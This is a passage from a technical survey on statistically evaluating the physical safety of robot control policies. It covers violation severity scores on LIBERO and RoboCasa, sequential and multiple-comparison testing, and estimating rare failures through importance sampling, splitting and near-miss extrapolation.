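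The VSI combines how often a policy is unsafe with how bad its violations are. Dividing it by the share of unsafe episodes gives the average severity of an unsafe episode, shown in the last column:

| Benchmark and policy | Success | Unsafe episodes | VSI | Severity when unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 22.6% | 0.174 | 0.77 |
| LIBERO, GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 0.169 | 0.60 |
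| LIBERO, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.6% | 22.4% | 0.147 | 0.66 |
| LIBERO, VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 18.0% | 0.104 | 0.58 |
| RoboCasa, $\pi_0$ | 32.4% | 55.9% | 0.318 | 0.57 |
| RoboCasa, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 42.3% | 48.8% | 0.195 | 0.40 |

Among the fifteen LIBERO policies with more than 90% success, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 18% for VLA-Adapter to 28% for GR00T-N1.7. GR00T-N1.7 was unsafe more often than OpenVLA-7B, but its violations were milder, so the two have almost the same VSI. This result depends partly on the decision to give every self-contact the maximum score. OpenVLA-7B's arm touched itself in about 7% of episodes, and these contacts account for 0.07 of its VSI of 0.174.

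On RoboCasa-365, Fan and colleagues contrast $\pi_0$'s high VSI with its 12.3% rate of unsafe successes, the lowest of the nine models. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the model rarely succeeded and more than half of all its episodes were unsafe.

The VSI is an average, so it has the same weakness as mean cost. It also counts contacts of 400 N and 4,000 N the same, so it can't distinguish bad impacts from catastrophic ones. Fan and colleagues do report unsafe successes by severity. On average, LIBERO models had fewer unsafe successes than RoboCasa models (17.9% of episodes against 25.1%), but more at the maximum score (7.1% against 4.5%).

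#### Does success predict safety?

Fan and colleagues measured the relation between success and safety with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across 76 combinations of a policy and a task group, $\tau$ was 0.53. But 78% of the pairs compare results from different task groups, and some groups, such as kitchen tasks, lower both success and safety.

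Within groups, $\tau$ was only 0.34, so the more successful of two policies was also the safer one about two thirds of the time, ignoring ties. The most successful policy was also the safest in two of the five groups. A pooled correlation would overstate how useful the success rate is for choosing a safe model.

Some tasks also provide little information about how the models differ. In the task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every model involved a violation. Either the task requires such contact or all the models learned similar behavior, and the data are not enough to determine which.

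#### Sensitivity to the thresholds

The share of unsafe episodes depends heavily on the force limit:

| Force limit | LIBERO, unsafe episodes | RoboCasa, unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 39.1% | 73.7% |
| 200 N | 21.9% | 50.9% |
| 500 N | 13.0% | 23.2% |

Rankings were more stable than these rates. Fan and colleagues made six moderate changes to the thresholds and compared the new rankings with the originals. The average $\tau$ was 0.84, but in 33 of the 90 comparisons no score changed, so the rankings were necessarily identical. In the other 57, $\tau$ averaged 0.75 and the safest model stayed the same in 39. Raising the force limit to 500 N changed the safest model, or created a tie for first place, in all five groups.

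Many of the force violations on LIBERO lasted a single control step of 50 milliseconds. The physics engine is not very accurate for such brief impacts. When Fan and colleagues required the force to stay above the limit for two steps, 64% of LIBERO's force violations disappeared. The fifteen high-success policies were then unsafe in 10–22% of episodes, down from 18–28%. Successful policies are still often unsafe under this rule, but small differences between models may not persist.

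The RoboCasa models also form two groups, of four and five, with independently drawn seeds, so comparisons between the groups are unpaired. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranked sixth of nine by safety, but it was only 3 points behind the top model, RLDX-1, which was in the other group. With 900 episodes each, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points even if all episodes are independent, so the ranking is weak evidence that Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is less safe than RLDX-1.

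### When a safety monitor favours one architecture

Policies with similar success rates can fail in different ways. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compares VQ-BeT, which builds actions from a fixed set of learned movements, with Diffusion Policy. Both had to push a T-shaped block into place in the same 200 simulated episodes, with the same speed limit.

| Measure | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy |
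|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 56.5% | 58% |
| Speed-limit violations | 1,847 | 772 |
| Average jerk | 21.6 | 8.0 |
| Stalled steps | 1 | 117 |

VQ-BeT would look 2.4 times as unsafe if speed violations were the safety cost, whereas Diffusion Policy would look far worse if stalling counted instead. Neither measure shows whether anything was damaged. When comparing architectures, it is better to score physical effects such as contact force and to use motion features only for diagnosis.

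Gupta also tested which of these features predict task failure, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher value of the feature than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A third policy, ACT, had to pass a cube from one robot arm to another.

| Feature of the motion | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
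|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent reversals of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

A shield that stops the robot when its motion becomes jerky might therefore work well for VQ-BeT and fail for Diffusion Policy. Testing both policies with that shield would favour VQ-BeT. In a comparison of complete systems, each policy should have a monitor suited to it, calibrated on separate episodes to the same false-alarm rate.

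The study is weak evidence about architectures in general. It tested one pretrained policy per architecture, all in simulation, and Diffusion Policy had seven times as many parameters as VQ-BeT. ACT ran on a different task with 50 episodes, so its results mix the effects of architecture and task. Gupta describes Diffusion Policy's failures as smooth but stalled, yet the policy stalled for only 117 steps across 200 episodes, and stalling predicted failure no better than chance. The monitors predict task failure rather than harm, and the two need not occur together.

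### When to stop testing

Stopping a comparison as soon as the result looks favorable increases the chance of error, as it does when certifying a single controller. Suppose two controllers are equally safe, and someone tests for a difference at the 5% level after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 episodes per controller, stopping as soon as the result is significant. Each test on its own has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one false alarm across the five tests is about 14%.

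Snyder and colleagues designed a test called STEP that allows a check after every trial. The evaluator first chooses the permitted error $\alpha$ and the maximum number of trials per policy, $N_{\max}$. The test then spreads the permitted error over the trials. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the chance of having declared it better by trial $n$ must satisfy

$$P(\text{false claim by trial } n) \le \alpha\,\frac{n}{N_{\max}} .$$

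Before testing starts, a program calculates how likely each possible pair of success counts is when the two policies are equally good. It then marks as many pairs as possible as grounds for stopping while keeping the probability of stopping when the policies are equally good within a limit. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $N_{\max} = 50$, this limit is 0.01 after ten trials and 0.05 after all fifty.

In a simplified example, if two policies both succeed half the time, the chance that one succeeds in all of its first four trials while the other fails in all four is $1/256$, or 0.0039. The chance is lower at any other shared success rate. The limit after four trials is 0.004, so an evaluator who sees this result may stop. After three trials the chance is $1/64$, or about 0.016, which is above the limit of 0.003, so testing has to continue.

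In simulations with equal policies, Snyder and colleagues confirmed that STEP stayed within the permitted error rate, while repeatedly applying Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed number of trials, did not. On the towel task, STEP needed 19 to 23 trials per policy to detect the difference, depending on $N_{\max}$, so at least 27 of the 50 trials were unnecessary. When two VLAs put a carrot on a plate with success rates of 68% and 76%, STEP reached no decision after 100 trials each, which does not show that the policies are equally good.

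STEP was most useful when one outcome was rare. In a simulated stacking task where the two policies had success rates of 0% and 3%, it needed 225 trials per policy, while a method that allows unlimited testing needed 329. Comparing rare safety failures is a similar problem, with an outcome such as "cost above 100" in place of success. However, STEP treats the two policies' outcomes as independent, so it does not use the extra precision of matched pairs.

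#### Comparing many controllers

The eighteen policies on LIBERO form 153 pairs. If all the policies were equally safe, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about eight false differences on average, so it is easy to find a striking pair. For example, GR00T-N1.7 and $\pi_0$ have nearly equal success rates, but 72.0% and 77.5% of their episodes, respectively, were safe. Treating the episodes as independent gives a p-value of about 0.01, which would be fair evidence if someone had chosen this pair in advance, but is weak evidence if they picked it from the 153 after seeing the results.

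The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. For 153 pairs, each p-value would have to be below 0.03%, which requires many more episodes. Holm's method is less demanding. With three comparisons and a total error of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 1.67%. If it is, the next must be below 2.5% and the last below 5%. The chance of any false claim stays within 5% because the method reuses the error allowance of comparisons already found significant.

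*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to sequential testing. It gives more of the initial allowance to pairs that earlier evidence, such as simulation results, suggests are easy to separate, then uses the results so far to choose which policy to run next. If the earlier evidence is wrong, testing takes longer, but the error guarantee still holds. The evaluator can stop at any point, though some pairs may remain undecided. *AnyRank* needed up to 50% fewer robot trials than other methods that control the error.

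The same caution applies to choices of budget, threshold and safety score, since each choice adds a chance of finding a false difference. The evaluator should name one main comparison in advance and label the rest as exploratory.

STEP handles yes-or-no outcomes, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential comparison to graded scores. The ranking method of Badithela and colleagues also accepts bounded graded scores, but it compares means rather than CVaR. An evaluator who cares about the tail can fix a threshold $t$ in advance and score each episode by its cost above $t$, $\max(C - t, 0)$. This score is bounded if episodes have a time limit and a maximum cost per step, and its mean depends only on episodes whose cost exceeds $t$.

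## Estimating rare failures in simulation

To compare controllers at a threshold such as "cost above 100", an evaluator needs episodes that exceed it. If a controller fails badly in 1 of every 10,000 episodes, most tests of ordinary size contain no such failure. Plain simulation, also called naive Monte Carlo, runs $N$ episodes under ordinary conditions and divides the number of failures by $N$. If the true failure probability is $\mu$, the relative standard error of the result is

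$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu N}} .$$

Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about a million episodes, roughly 100 of which fail. If each episode takes 20 seconds to simulate, that is 230 days on one processor. The zero-failure rule can put an upper limit on the failure rate using far fewer episodes, provided none of them fail, but it doesn't estimate the rate itself.

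*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in a simulated humanoid that learned to stand. The median policy of the five trained fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than were used in training.

Importance sampling and importance splitting can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed to estimate a rare failure rate. Importance sampling simulates dangerous conditions more often than they normally occur, then corrects the estimate for the difference. Importance splitting leaves conditions at their normal frequency but restarts episodes from points where they have already become dangerous.

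### Importance sampling

Let $x$ stand for everything random in an episode, such as starting positions, gusts of wind and sensor noise, and let $p(x)$ be its probability density under ordinary conditions. Let $1_F(x)$ equal 1 if the episode fails and 0 otherwise. For any other density $q(x)$ that is positive wherever a failure is possible,

$$\mu = \int 1_F(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int 1_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx .$$

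The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn from $q$, which statisticians call the proposal. The tester can therefore draw conditions $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from $q$, run the controller under each, and compute

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,1_F(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The weight $w$ is the likelihood ratio. If the proposal makes some condition 50 times as common as usual, a failure under that condition counts as one fiftieth of a failure. Over many repeated tests, the estimates average out to the true probability.

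Suppose a drone crashes if a gust $x$ exceeds 3.72, where gusts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The crash probability is then almost exactly 1 in 10,000. If the tester moves the mean of the gusts to 3.72, half of the runs crash, and each crash has the weight

$$w(x) = e^{-3.72x + 6.92} .$$

A gust of 3.72 has a weight of 0.00099. A gust of 4.72 is much rarer in reality, so its weight is 0.000024. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% now takes about 420 runs instead of a million.

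Causing more failures does not always give a better estimate. When the simulated gusts have a mean of 6, 99% of the runs crash, but getting the error down to 10% takes about 5,300 runs. This is because gusts between 3.72 and 4.2 account for 87% of the real crash probability, and only 2.5% of the runs fall in that range.

The ideal proposal is the ordinary distribution restricted to failures, $q^*(x) = 1_F(x)\,p(x)/\mu$. Every run drawn from it would fail and have weight $\mu$, so a single run would give $\mu$ exactly. Nobody can use it directly, because it contains the unknown $\mu$, but it is a useful target for choosing a practical one.

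The same weights work for graded costs. Replacing $1_F(x)$ with the cost above a threshold $t$, $\max(C-t, 0)$, gives the average excess used in the CVaR formula. A proposal that estimates the failure rate well may not estimate this average well, because the highest-cost failures contribute more to it.

### Choosing a proposal by cross-entropy

The cross-entropy method looks for a good proposal $q_\theta$ within a family of simple distributions, such as normal distributions with an adjustable mean. It chooses the one closest to $q^*$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This amounts to maximising

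$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[1_F(x)\,\log q_\theta(x)\right],$$

which means fitting the proposal to the conditions of failed episodes. At the start there are hardly any failed episodes to fit, so the method begins with an easier definition of failure and tightens it.

In the drone example, a program first draws 1,000 gusts from the ordinary distribution. The strongest 10% exceed about 1.28 and average 1.75, so the next proposal has a mean of 1.75. The strongest 10% of its gusts exceed about 3.04. Because these gusts come from the proposal rather than the ordinary distribution, the program weights them by $p/q$ before averaging and gets a mean of 3.3. In the next round, a third of the gusts exceed 3.72 and crash the drone, so the program can fit the proposal to actual crashes, and the mean settles at 3.96. The program then needs about 420 fresh runs from this proposal to estimate the crash probability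 with 10% error, for a total of 3,420 runs.

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to simulated highway driving. The tested car shared a 2 km stretch of road with five others controlled by neural networks trained on recorded traffic. The proposal could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 weights in the networks. The danger score was the shortest time to collision during the run. Under the fitted proposals, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it were 20% faster.

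They produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. For a car that steers by laser scanner, the results at the strictest threshold were:

| Method | Runs in the estimate | Estimated probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 0.0020% | 0.0009% |
| Plain | 100,000 | 0.0020% | 0.0014% |
| Plain | 1,300,000 | 0.0012% | 0.0003% |

The table excludes the 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000) used to fit the proposal. Plain simulation with the same total of 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 0.0005%, so the cross-entropy method was no more efficient for this one estimate. Fitting took only 20,000 runs for a camera-based car, and one fitted proposal can be used for several thresholds.

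Across the two cars and eight thresholds, the cross-entropy estimate was below the best plain estimate seven times. The thresholds overlap, so these are not independent checks, and most of the gaps are within the statistical error. But two gaps are about 2.5 standard errors wide, as one would expect if the proposals covered some kinds of dangerous event poorly. O'Kelly and colleagues restricted how far the proposals could move from ordinary traffic, partly to keep the weights numerically stable.

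### Importance splitting

Importance splitting uses a danger score that rises as an episode approaches failure. If an episode must pass through $K$ levels of the score before it fails, then

$$\mu = \mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \dots \times \mu_K,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the probability that an episode reaches level $k$ after reaching the level before it. Suppose a robot comes within 2 m of a person in a tenth of episodes, within 1 m in a tenth of those, within 0.5 m in a tenth of those, and touches the person in a tenth of those. The probability of contact is 0.0001, but no single step is rare.

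*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (López, 2026) describes the procedure for wireless networks, and it works the same way for a robot. A program starts 1,000 episodes and stops each one when it reaches the 2 m level or ends. About 100 reach the level, and the program saves the complete simulator state when each does. It then draws 1,000 starting points from the saved states, with repeats, and continues each with fresh random numbers until the robot comes within 1 m or the episode ends. After repeating this for the remaining levels, it multiplies the shares of episodes that reached the next level at each of the four stages.

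With $M$ runs per level, the relative variance is approximately

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1-\mu_k}{\mu_k M} .$$

With four levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1 and 1,000 runs, the squared relative error is $4 \times 9/1000 = 0.036$, which gives a relative error of 19%. With plain simulation, 4,000 episodes give a relative error of 158% and have a 67% chance of containing no contact. Reaching 19% would take about 278,000 episodes. The runs after the first level also tend to be shorter, because they start partway through an episode.

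The figure of 19% assumes that all runs are independent, but about ten runs at the second level share each saved state. If the first 100 close approaches happen to include few fast-moving people, that bias carries over to every later level. The real error is therefore usually larger. A tester can measure the error by repeating the whole procedure, say ten times with new random numbers, and comparing the estimates.

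The number of levels has little effect on the error as long as each step is fairly likely. With the same 4,000 runs, two levels with a step probability of 0.01 give a relative error of 31%, and eight levels with a step probability of 0.32 give 19%, no better than four levels. With very few levels, all runs may end before reaching the next one, as Dengler, Budde and Carnevali (2026) note in *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting*. With very many, saving and restarting states takes up much of the computing time.

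If the probabilities of the levels are unknown, the tester can set each level as testing proceeds, for instance at the score that the most dangerous 10% of runs reach. López instead keeps levels with a practical meaning and continues runs at each level until enough have reached the next one. This puts more effort into the difficult steps but introduces a small bias, because the stopping point depends on the results.

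Splitting cuts off every run that falls short of a level, however close it came. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaces the cut-off with a gradual penalty, which gives a run less weight the further it is from failure. The method raises the penalty in steps and multiplies the ratios between steps, much as splitting multiplies the shares. The gradual penalty also lets the method use the gradient of the safety score, which shows how to change the conditions to make the episode more dangerous. This requires a simulator that supplies gradients, or a good approximation of such a simulator.

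### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

Some methods, such as adaptive stress testing, only look for failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) describes adaptive stress testing as a search for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the disturbances and earns reward both for causing a failure and for choosing disturbances that are likely in practice.

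The result helps with debugging but isn't a failure rate. The likelihood of one sequence of gusts shows how plausible it is relative to another, but the failure rate depends on how many other sequences also cause a crash. A search may also keep returning to the same failure and miss the rest.

Testers can reweight the results of a search to estimate the failure probability if they know how likely the search was to choose each condition. This doesn't work for a search that always tests the most promising point, because every other point has no chance of being chosen. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a way to combine search and estimation. The method guides the search with a surrogate, a statistical model of where the system fails that takes little compute to run. It then weights the tested points by how likely they are in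 operation. For systems with random outcomes, it divides the weighted failures by the sum of all weights. This estimate approaches the true probability as the number of samples grows, but it can be biased when there are few.

Uesato and colleagues tested both tasks on the same policies. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure $f(x)$ from an episode's initial conditions. These were the track shape for a simulated racing car and the starting pose for a simulated humanoid. Since the final policies rarely failed, they trained the network mostly on episodes from earlier versions of each policy, which failed more often.

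To search for a failure, they drew many initial conditions and ran the one with the highest predicted risk. To estimate the failure rate, they drew conditions with a density proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root comes from minimising the variance of the estimate when the outcome is still partly random after the initial conditions are fixed. If one kind of start fails 1% of the time and another 0.01%, this density multiplies the ratio of risky to safe starts by ten, whereas weighting by $f(x)$ itself would multiply it by a hundred.

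| Task | Policy | Plain episodes | Guided episodes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Racing car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 |
| Estimate the rate | Racing car | 11,000 | 750 | 14 |
| Estimate the rate | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 |

The search figures are medians over five policies. The rate figures are the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% probability. The gain for the humanoid drops from 3,100 for search to 34 for rate estimation because a search can stop at one failure, whereas estimating the rate requires sampling every kind of failure that contributes much to it.

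Even a rough estimate can help choose a policy. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training. In plain simulation, 36 of them never fell, so they could not be ranked. The version chosen using the guided estimates fell less than a third as often as a version chosen using plain simulation would have on average.

### Proposals that respond to the state

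A disturbance at every step makes importance sampling harder, because the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of all its steps. Suppose a proposal shifts a normally distributed disturbance by 0.2 standard deviations at each of 200 steps. The mean squared weight, which is 1 when all weights are equal, rises to $e^{8}$, or about 3,000. If the proposal shifts the disturbance at only ten steps, the mean squared weight is about 1.5. A good proposal therefore shifts the disturbance only at steps where the shift makes failure more likely.

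Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to choose the distribution of each disturbance $x_t$ from the current state $s_t$. If $d$ is the ordinary distribution of disturbances and $q_\theta$ is the network's, the weight of an episode of $T$ steps is

$$w = \frac{d(x_1 \mid s_1)}{q_\theta(x_1 \mid s_1)} \times \dots \times \frac{d(x_T \mid s_T)}{q_\theta(x_T \mid s_T)} .$$

The probabilities for the physics, the sensors and the controller's own choices appear in both the ordinary density and the proposal, so they cancel. The tester doesn't need to know them, which is why the method works for a black box.

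The network learns from a set of stored episodes. In each round, it generates new episodes, and each new episode may replace a stored one, with a probability that depends on how likely it is under ordinary conditions and how close it came to failure. The program then adjusts the network to make the disturbances in the stored episodes more likely. It gives near misses a small weight as failures, since otherwise the first rounds would have almost nothing to learn from.

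They tested it on four systems, with ten trials of 50,000 episodes each. The cross-entropy method in the comparison used a proposal that ignores the state. The last three columns give the average size of the error relative to the true probability:

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Plain | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 20 | 0.0020% | 81% | 53% | 6% |
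| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | 0.0059% | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 0.0022% | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 0.0066% | 74% | 113% | 9% |

For the F-16, the network mostly left the sensor readings unchanged until just before the aircraft began to pull up. It then added error to the measured roll angle, which delayed the manoeuvre. Timing disturbances in this way requires a proposal that depends on the state.

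The "true" probabilities come from 10 million plain episodes per system. The pendulum's episodes contain only about 196 failures, so the reference has an error of about 7%, as large as the error of the new method. The comparison still clearly favours the state-dependent proposal over the others. It is less clear how well this proposal would work with a learned policy that sees camera images, since the pendulum, the car and the F-16 all follow hand-written rules and their states have at most 13 dimensions.

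### Certifying a set of starting conditions

Clopper-Pearson intervals don't apply to importance sampling estimates, because the failures have unequal weights. Dietrich and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds for a finite number of runs. It bounds how often a more detailed simulation fails from starting conditions that a simplified model classifies as safe.

Their program first explores the set with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts where failures lie and how uncertain each prediction is. It draws a boundary around the region that seems prone to failure and builds a distribution $s(x)$ that covers it. The proposal mixes this distribution with the ordinary one:

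$$q(x) = \alpha\,s(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad w(x) \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha} .$$

This is a defensive mixture. If half of the runs come from the ordinary distribution, no weight exceeds 2, and reaching a given error takes at most about twice as many runs as in plain simulation, however bad $s$ is.

Let $\bar Z$ and $V$ be the mean and the variance of the weighted outcomes $w(x_i)\,1_F(x_i)$. With confidence $1-\beta$,

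$$\mu \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(1-\alpha)(N-1)} .$$

In one test, a car had to brake behind another. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car managed only 3 m/s², so 0.845% of the supposedly safe starts led to a collision. The starts that failed were close to the edge of the supposedly safe set. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the limit and the true rate shrank about tenfold, whereas the gap for the usual binomial limit would shrink about threefold.

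The gain was smaller for a quadrotor that had 12 state variables and had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the weighted limit was 1.38% and the binomial limit was 1.43%, both at 99.9999% confidence. The reference value was 1.37%. The estimated failure region missed some failures.

Both failure rates are near 1%, which plain simulation can measure to within 10% in about 10,000 runs. The formula is less useful for rarer failures because, at 95% confidence with an equal mixture, its last term alone is about $17/N$, nearly six times the $3/N$ bound from a plain test with no failures. To certify a rate below 1 in 10,000, this method would need over 170,000 runs even if none failed.

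### How an estimate can go wrong

#### A missed kind of failure

Suppose the drone also crashes if a gust from the other side exceeds 3.72. The crash probability is now 2 in 10,000, but a tester who centres the proposal on +3.72 will estimate 1 in 10,000, with an apparent error of 10%. Each run has only about a 1 in 20 trillion chance of containing a strong enough gust from the other side. Such a gust would have a weight of about a billion, which keeps the method correct on average, but no realistic test will contain one.

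This happened with the pendulum, which can fall to either side. The cross-entropy proposal in the study by Delecki and colleagues pushed it only one way, and the estimates were slightly less than half the true value. Because their standard deviation over ten trials was only 5% of the true value, repeating the test would have made the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

A common cause is a rule that moves a single proposal towards the most promising sample. Such a rule can converge on one kind of failure and miss others that matter just as much, as Helal and Elvira (2025) explain in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*. Their method uses several proposals at once and computes each weight from the density of the whole mixture, so a run from one proposal keeps a moderate weight even if it lands among the failures that another proposal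 covers.

#### A few large weights

If a few of the possible runs have much larger weights than the rest, the estimate depends on whether the test includes them. In the drone example with a mean gust of 6, a test of 100 runs has an 8% chance of containing no gust between 3.72 and 4.2. When that happens, the estimate averages about a seventh of the true probability, even though nearly all the runs crash.

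A useful check is the effective number of failures,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where the sums cover the failed runs. In a test of 420 runs, it is about 81 for the proposal centred on 3.72 and about 8 for the one centred on 6. The check doesn't detect a missed kind of failure. For the drone that can crash from either side, it still gives about 81.

Proposals that are too narrow can also cause large weights. In the highway study, the fitted distributions of starting conditions had half the variance of the original ones, which concentrates runs on known dangers but can leave the remaining failures with large weights. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) adds a heavy-tailed distribution to the proposal to cover unusual conditions, and reduces that distribution's share as the fit improves. The method starts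 with about 20 other components and removes those it doesn't need, so the number of failure types doesn't have to be guessed in advance.

#### A misleading danger score

Splitting depends heavily on the danger score. If the score is the distance to a person, a robot moving slowly 0.5 m away ranks as more dangerous than one racing towards the person from 2 m away. The program makes many copies of the slow robot and may discard the fast one. If only one of the 100 saved states at some level can lead to a collision, the estimate varies enormously depending on whether the program copies that state. The estimates still average to the right value over many repetitions, but most of them are too low.

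Dengler and colleagues describe a power supply with a battery backup and a grid connection, which fails only if the backup goes down before the grid. The quickest way to failure is for the backup to fail twice in short succession while the grid stays up as long as possible. A score that only counts broken components doesn't capture this, so their score includes the time remaining on each component. For a robot, the equivalent would be a score based on time to collision instead of distance.

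Some failures happen without warning. If a vision system suddenly mistakes a hand for a tool, the robot may go from a low danger score to injuring someone within a few steps, with no intermediate level at which to split. Importance sampling over lighting and object appearance would be a better choice here.

#### A simulator that cannot restart

To continue an episode from the middle, the program must restore everything that affects what happens next. This includes the robot's position and speed, the policy's memory, any actions left over from the last chunk, and the shield's internal state. If the program restores the robot's position and speed but clears the shield's estimate of the floor's grip, the continued runs test a different controller.

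The continued runs also need fresh randomness. If the layout is random but the physics and the policy are deterministic, every copy of a saved state has the same future, and splitting gains nothing. Subset simulation, which Helal and Elvira build on, is an alternative here. It makes small random changes to the starting conditions of the more dangerous episodes, reruns those episodes from the beginning, and keeps the changes if the episode stays above the current danger level. It doesn't need to restart from saved states, but each run must simulate a full episode.

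All these methods also assume that the ordinary distribution $p(x)$ is correct. If the simulator makes strong gusts ten times too rare, even a perfect estimate of the simulated failure rate will be far below the real one.

### Proposals for shielded controllers

A shield changes which conditions are dangerous. Suppose a robot without a shield injures someone in 101 of every 100,000 episodes. In 100 of these, a person steps close to the arm, and in the other, the camera fails to detect the person. The shield prevents those 100 injuries but not the one that follows a missed detection, because it uses the same camera.

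If the tester fits a proposal to the unshielded robot's failures, about 99% of which involve people stepping close, the proposal will make close approaches common and probably leave missed detections as rare as they were. If the tester then samples 10,000 shielded runs from this proposal, there is a 90% chance that none will contain an injury, which would make the estimate zero. The tester might conclude that the shield works perfectly, although the true injury rate is 1 in 100,000.

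A mixed proposal can cover both controllers. For example, a third of the runs could come from the proposal with close approaches, a third from one that degrades the camera image so that 10% of shielded runs end in injury, and a third from the ordinary distribution. Ten thousand shielded runs would then contain about 330 injuries, with an average weight of about 0.0003. The ordinary third keeps every weight at 3 or less. It can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought of, but only if they are fairly common. With 3,333 ordinary runs, a failure that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 episodes could easily go unnoticed.

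The tester still has to discover that missed detections matter. Uesato and colleagues did not test shields, but their approach suggests one way to do this. They used weaker versions of a strong policy to learn where it fails, assuming that the weaker versions fail in related ways. For a shielded robot, the natural weaker version is the same robot with a weaker shield, such as one with a smaller safety margin, a slower reaction or a noisier camera. An unshielded robot is a poor substitute because removing the shield changes the kind of failure.

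Uesato and colleagues also suggest running plain simulation alongside the guided method and using the plain estimate if the plain episodes include several failures. This at most doubles the amount of simulation. Plain simulation would help with the shielded robot only after several hundred thousand episodes, but a few thousand are enough to check the guided estimate for the unshielded one.

Running both controllers under the same draws from a mixed proposal gives matched pairs of runs. If all the randomness comes from the initial conditions, the two runs in a pair have the same weight. If the proposal responds to the state, the two runs receive different disturbances after the shield first intervenes, so each needs its own weight, computed from the disturbances it received.

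Splitting can also be used to compare controllers. López saves the states that a baseline system reaches at each danger level and continues each of them under several alternative policies. The same method would show how well a shield rescues the robot from situations that are already dangerous. But the saved states would come from runs without the shield. Suppose 10% of unshielded runs come within 1 m of a person, and when the shield is switched on at that point, 1% of the continued runs end in contact. The product, 0.1%, is the contact rate for a shield that switches on only at 1 m. A shield that is active from the start may keep the robot further away or bring it to the 1 m level more slowly, so measuring its failure rate requires a separate splitting run.

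## Extrapolating from near misses and from simulation to real robots

Importance sampling and splitting require a simulator that the tester controls. A real robot can't be copied in the middle of an episode, and making it hit people more often would be dangerous. But testers can learn more from a small amount of real data by extrapolating from near misses, which usually occur even in a modest number of episodes, or by adding results from a large simulation, which can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Both methods rely on assumptions that are hard to check.

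### From near misses to contact

A simple near-miss measure is the smallest gap between the robot and a person during an episode. It ignores speed, so many traffic researchers prefer time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. If a gripper is 0.3 m from a person's hand and approaching at 0.6 m/s, the time to collision is 0.5 seconds. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version, which measures the gap between two cars along their relative direction of travel and is infinite if they would miss each other.

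The peaks-over-threshold method estimates the probability of contact from such measurements. The tester chooses a warning threshold, keeps only the episodes that pass it, and records how far past it each one went. According to extreme value theory, these excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution if the threshold is strict enough. (EVO, the training algorithm described earlier, fits the same curve to episodic costs.) If a share $p_u$ of episodes passes the threshold and contact lies a distance $y_c$ beyond it,

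$$P(\text{contact}) = p_u\left(1+\frac{\xi\,y_c}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

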